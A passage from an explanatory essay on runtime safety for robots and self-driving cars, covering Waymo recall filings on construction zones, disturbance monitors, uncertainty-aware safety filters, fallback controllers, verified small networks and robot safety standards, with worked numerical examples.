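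The cars could enter the closure while staying on the map and on permitted types of road. A lane that was open in the afternoon can be full of workers by night, at the same coordinates. This boundary of the operating domain moves, so the car has to detect it with its sensors or receive its location from someone else.

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 times that Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones that spring. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software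 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, a little over four months before the incident near Burlingame.

The seven entries on 18 May also show a problem with counting trips as independent trials. Cars that run the same software near the same cones can all make the same mistake. The rule of three then overstates how much evidence a clean record provides.

A car may detect a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane it had detected, but not stop. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary fix. Narrowing the domain in this way can reduce a risk before engineers have corrected the software, but it also means fewer trips.

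Officials can also declare a temporary no-entry area for driverless cars during a public safety incident, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars must stay out, and any already inside must leave. The cars then don't have to recognize the danger themselves, but someone has to declare the area before a car reaches it.

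### Checking the disturbance bound

Software can check some of a safety proof's assumptions directly. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) compare the disturbance a robot experiences with the range its proof assumes. They first compute a safe set using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A learning program can control the robot freely inside that set, but a safe controller takes over at the edge.

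During operation, the software subtracts the acceleration predicted by the motion model from the measured acceleration. The difference is the disturbance, and a Gaussian process uses these measurements to update its estimate of the disturbance at the robot's current state. If the estimate has mean m and standard deviation s, and the proof assumes a disturbance between w₋ and w₊, the probability that the assumption is correct there is

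λ = Φ((w₊ − m)/s) − Φ((w₋ − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The safe controller also takes over whenever λ falls below a chosen threshold, even deep inside the safe set.

Suppose the cart's proof assumes that the floor pulls it sideways by at most 1 cm per step, and the initial estimate gives a 95% probability that the pull is within this range. If new measurements move the mean from 0 to 0.5 cm without changing the spread, λ falls to 83%, and it falls to 50% if the mean reaches 1 cm. A threshold close to 95% causes interventions after minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the cart continue for longer with a bound that may be wrong.

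A new safe set takes longer to compute than λ. In one experiment, a quadrotor took about two seconds to recalculate its safe set from ten seconds of flight data. The new set was too large because it was based on so little data. The monitor detected that the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the assumed limit, and it kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a later calculation produced a smaller set.

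Fisac and colleagues also tested an unexpected disturbance by switching on a fan near the floor while a quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path. The assumed disturbance was at most 2 m/s². The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the monitor. With it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch, climbed away and avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

The demonstration used one kind of disturbance, and the version of the monitor that flew has only a local guarantee. With probability at least λ, the safe controller keeps the robot's computed safety margin from shrinking at its current state. A guarantee for the whole flight would require checking the disturbance throughout a region, including places the robot hasn't visited. Fisac and colleagues describe such a check, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once.

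### Recognizing unfamiliar predictions

A disturbance monitor compares measurements with the predictions of a motion model. Robots that work from camera images often use a learned world model instead, which compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy show how such a model can fail, using a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a forbidden region. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump back to a safe area. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would allow the car to enter the region.

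Their method, UNISafe, trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much they disagree. It calculates

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If every predictor gives a block an equal chance of falling left or right, u is zero, because they agree about the randomness. If half are sure that it will fall left and the others are sure that it will fall right, u is large. Such disagreement suggests that the training data contained too little information about the situation.

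UNISafe treats any prediction with u above a threshold as a failure, alongside known failures such as a falling block. It then uses reachability analysis to find actions that avoid both. The robot can therefore turn back before it enters an unfamiliar situation.

Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting conditions.

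| | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

By avoiding unfamiliar predictions, UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, and more attempts succeeded. But the robot still failed in one of every five attempts, and UNISafe overrode more than a third of its actions. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had originally toppled the tower.

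The threshold comes from conformal prediction on familiar recordings, and its guarantee limits only false alarms. On a new trip like those in the training data, most predictions will probably stay below the threshold. Predictions in a dangerous situation are not guaranteed to exceed it, because the predictors may all agree on the same wrong answer. In the car simulation, when the threshold was raised by 0.3, the filter recognized 43% of unsafe states instead of 95%.

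Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe does not formally guarantee zero failures. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. In an open environment, a new poster on the wall could break the assumption about visual distractions without making anything more dangerous.

### The delay before a monitor reacts

Suppose the cart is 10 cm off centre, at the edge of its dry-floor tube, when it reaches a wet patch. It now slips 5 cm per step towards the nearer rack. Even with its usual feedback, it passes the 30 cm limit on the seventh step, 0.7 seconds later.

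A monitor has to detect the change from noisy readings. If each position reading has a typical error of 3 cm, the difference between two readings has a typical error of about 4 cm, so an apparent 5 cm slip in one step could be measurement error. The monitor can add up the drift over several steps and raise an alarm when the total exceeds the assumed 1 cm per step by more than noise would plausibly produce.

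If the software allows for three times the typical error, it needs about four steps to detect the wet floor. If errors follow a bell curve, one check in 740 would give a false alarm on a floor that pulls the cart by exactly the permitted 1 cm, or one every 74 seconds at ten checks per second. Allowing for five times the typical error reduces false alarms to one in about four days, but detection then takes six steps, which leaves the cart with just over 1 cm of clearance. Braking from 1 m/s takes two seconds, so either alarm comes too late.

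The time needed to detect the problem, switch controllers and complete the safe response must be shorter than the time until no safe response remains. Tsai and colleagues note that sending commands more often is not enough, because the delay also includes processing the sensor data and finishing actions already under way.

Fisac and colleagues prove how long a disturbance bound is certain to remain valid if the disturbance changes smoothly. Suppose it is currently inside the bound by a margin g. The bound then holds for at least

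g / ((L_d + L_b) · v)

where v is the greatest speed at which the state can change. L_d and L_b limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change from one state to the next. If the cart's slip is 0.4 cm below a constant limit and can change by at most 0.02 cm per centimetre travelled, a cart moving at 1 m/s has at least 0.2 seconds. At the edge of an oil patch, where the slip jumps, the formula offers no warning time at all.

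The cart would do better to detect the water before reaching it, for example with a camera pointed several metres ahead. It could also drive more slowly wherever spills are likely. Both precautions have to take effect before the disturbance monitor can detect anything.

### Switching to a fallback

Runtime assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, combines a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, verified fallback. A monitor switches control between them. This lets a robot safely use a learned controller that nobody can verify, provided that the monitor always switches to the fallback in time.

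Let B be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe. The untrusted controller may continue for another decision period only if every state the robot could reach in that period is in B. Otherwise, the monitor must switch to the fallback immediately, while the robot is still in B. Pek and Althoff's cars satisfy this condition by keeping one verified fail-safe trajectory until they have found the next.

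The cart needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s if it can brake at 0.5 m/s². If the monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel another 0.1 m before it switches to the fallback, which is braking, so the switch has to happen at least 1.1 m before an obstacle. On a wet floor that allows only 0.2 m/s², stopping takes 2.5 m, and a cart that switches at 1.1 m hits the obstacle. The fallback fails along with the main controller because both depend on the floor's grip. A useful fallback shouldn't rely on the assumption whose failure triggers it, or should at least rely on a much weaker version of it.

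Cutting power to the motors stops many machines safely, but it would crash a quadrotor in mid-air, so a quadrotor needs a different fallback. In another flight test by Fisac and colleagues, a quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained learning controller, so it dropped. As it neared the floor, the safe controller applied full thrust and brought it to a hover. After about a minute of such interventions, the learning controller could roughly follow its intended path, and the quadrotor had never crashed.

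A walking humanoid can't safely freeze either. Picture its mass as a single point at height h above the ground. To come to rest, it needs to support itself about

v√(h/g)

ahead of that mass, where v is its forward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 1 m and v = 1 m/s, the distance is 32 cm. If its mass is directly above an ankle and its foot reaches 15 cm forward, it has to take another step to avoid falling. Its fallback works only if there is free, solid floor in the right place. At speeds below about 0.5 m/s, it could stop on the foot it is already standing on.

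The risk of spilling limits how hard a robot carrying a hot drink can brake. Suppose the cup is 8 cm wide and the drink is 1 cm below the rim. Under steady braking, the drink reaches the rim at about 2.5 m/s², so stopping from 1 m/s takes at least 20 cm. Braking suddenly can make the liquid rise about twice as far, which doubles the safe stopping distance to about 40 cm. A robot that could stop in 10 cm with an empty cup therefore has to start braking 30 cm earlier. Once stopped, it still has to keep the drink safe. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot that abandons a task while holding a load must first stabilize the load or put it down.

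A car that stops in a freeway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. A driver travelling at 105 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² covers about 128 m before stopping. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 m away, the driver can't stop in time. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer, but roadworks can close the shoulder as well as the lane. A minimal risk condition that works on a quiet street may therefore be unavailable when a car meets an unexpected freeway closure.

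### Proving one property of a small module

Engineers can't verify a large neural network that controls a robot with current tools. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this problem with a system called FEARL. A large model interprets images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers to a much smaller network. The smaller network also receives readings from simple safety sensors and chooses the final action. It has only two layers of 32 units, so verification software can analyse it.

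The property has this form:

if the sensor reading s lies in a listed region R, the small network never chooses an action listed as unsafe for R, whatever numbers the large model sends

The large model's numbers always lie between −1 and 1, and the property covers every combination of them. So a hallucination by the large model can't make the small network break the rule in any region where the property holds.

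For an indoor robot, s is a set of 11 distances measured by a laser scanner across the space ahead. One of the five rules forbids driving forward if the three middle distances are all 20 cm or less, so a chair leg that interrupts only one of those beams doesn't trigger it. The property also contains no motion model, so it covers only the choice of action, not its outcome. A proof that the robot never collides would need further assumptions about its motion, its surroundings and the accuracy of its sensors.

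The verification software divides the possible inputs into regions and searches for those in which the small network always obeys the rules. The resulting certificate is probabilistic. In the simulated tests, the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume was wrongly certified. Outside the certified regions, a separate program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

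A small error by volume can still matter if the robot often visits the wrong part. Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of rule violations by

0.005 × certified share × greatest concentration of visits

where a concentration of 1 means that the robot visits all inputs equally often. With 78.9% certified, the bound is 0.4% for equal visits. If the robot visits some inputs 100 times as often as that, it rises to 39%. Robots usually spend most of their time in a few kinds of situation, so the certified volume says little about the failure rate unless someone also measures where the robot goes.

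The simulated results were much better than this bound requires. SmolVLA, in the second row, is an existing model that turns images and language into robot actions.

| | Certified share | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
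| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shield eliminated observed violations in every case, but the success rate with SmolVLA fell by about 12 percentage points. This was the largest drop, even though that robot had the largest certified share in the table. Certification shows where the shield never has to act, but the drop in success depends on how often the robot enters the remaining regions and what it is trying to do there.

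Corsi and colleagues also ran a real wheeled robot 18 times in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. The robot never collided when the shield was active, compared with collisions in 27.8% of runs without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is good evidence that the shield helped, though 18 collision-free runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The sensor remains a weak point. If the laser scanner gets no valid reading in a direction, the real robot's software records the maximum distance of 3 m. A glass door that returns no signal would look like open space, and the small network could steer the robot towards it without violating the certified property. Corsi and colleagues' rules also leave out hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a glass placed too close to the edge of a table.

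### Separate safeguards and safety standards

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots using foundation models need several safeguards outside the model. A physical safety filter can prevent a collision but can't recognize when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model may recognize the danger but react too slowly to prevent a collision. Training the foundation model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour but provides no way to block a dangerous action when the training fails.

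Kim and colleagues propose monitors for perception, planning and control, connected to two gates. The first rejects unsafe plans and triggers replanning. The second checks individual movements and can apply a last-resort physical filter. Engineers could test and update these parts separately, and the large model could not bypass them. They also note that recordings of real robots rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a single learned safeguard would have little data on the cases that matter most.

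The argument for a separate physical filter is strong, because engineers can verify one without understanding the large model. But adding more modules may not cover the remaining hazards. Tsai and colleagues warn that a planner, monitor and controller may all rely on the same outdated information about the room. Safeguards can also conflict, as when an abrupt stop protects the arm but leaves the lamp's cord pulling on the pitcher. Waymo's recall filing describes a related problem, in which avoiding other freeway hazards could take priority over staying out of a construction zone.

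DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, is funding work on this problem through its SAFRON programme (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments), which closed to applications in January 2025. Its aim is to find ways to assure the behaviour of robots that follow ordinary language instructions in unrestricted settings. DARPA considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots because large models can hallucinate, reason with false confidence or obey manipulative instructions.

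Robot safety standards start from a machine's intended use. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the installations around them, where an engineer can assess the hazards of a particular task. ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots. According to Tsai and colleagues, it addresses dangers to people and, where relevant, to pets and property during intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable misuse includes more than a list of approved tasks, but it is still limited to what someone can anticipate.

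Humanoids are harder to stop safely because they need power to stay upright. Cutting power and applying the brakes can be a suitable emergency response for a fixed industrial arm, but a humanoid that loses power halfway through a step may fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. A separate standard in preparation, ISO 25785-1, is intended for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance.
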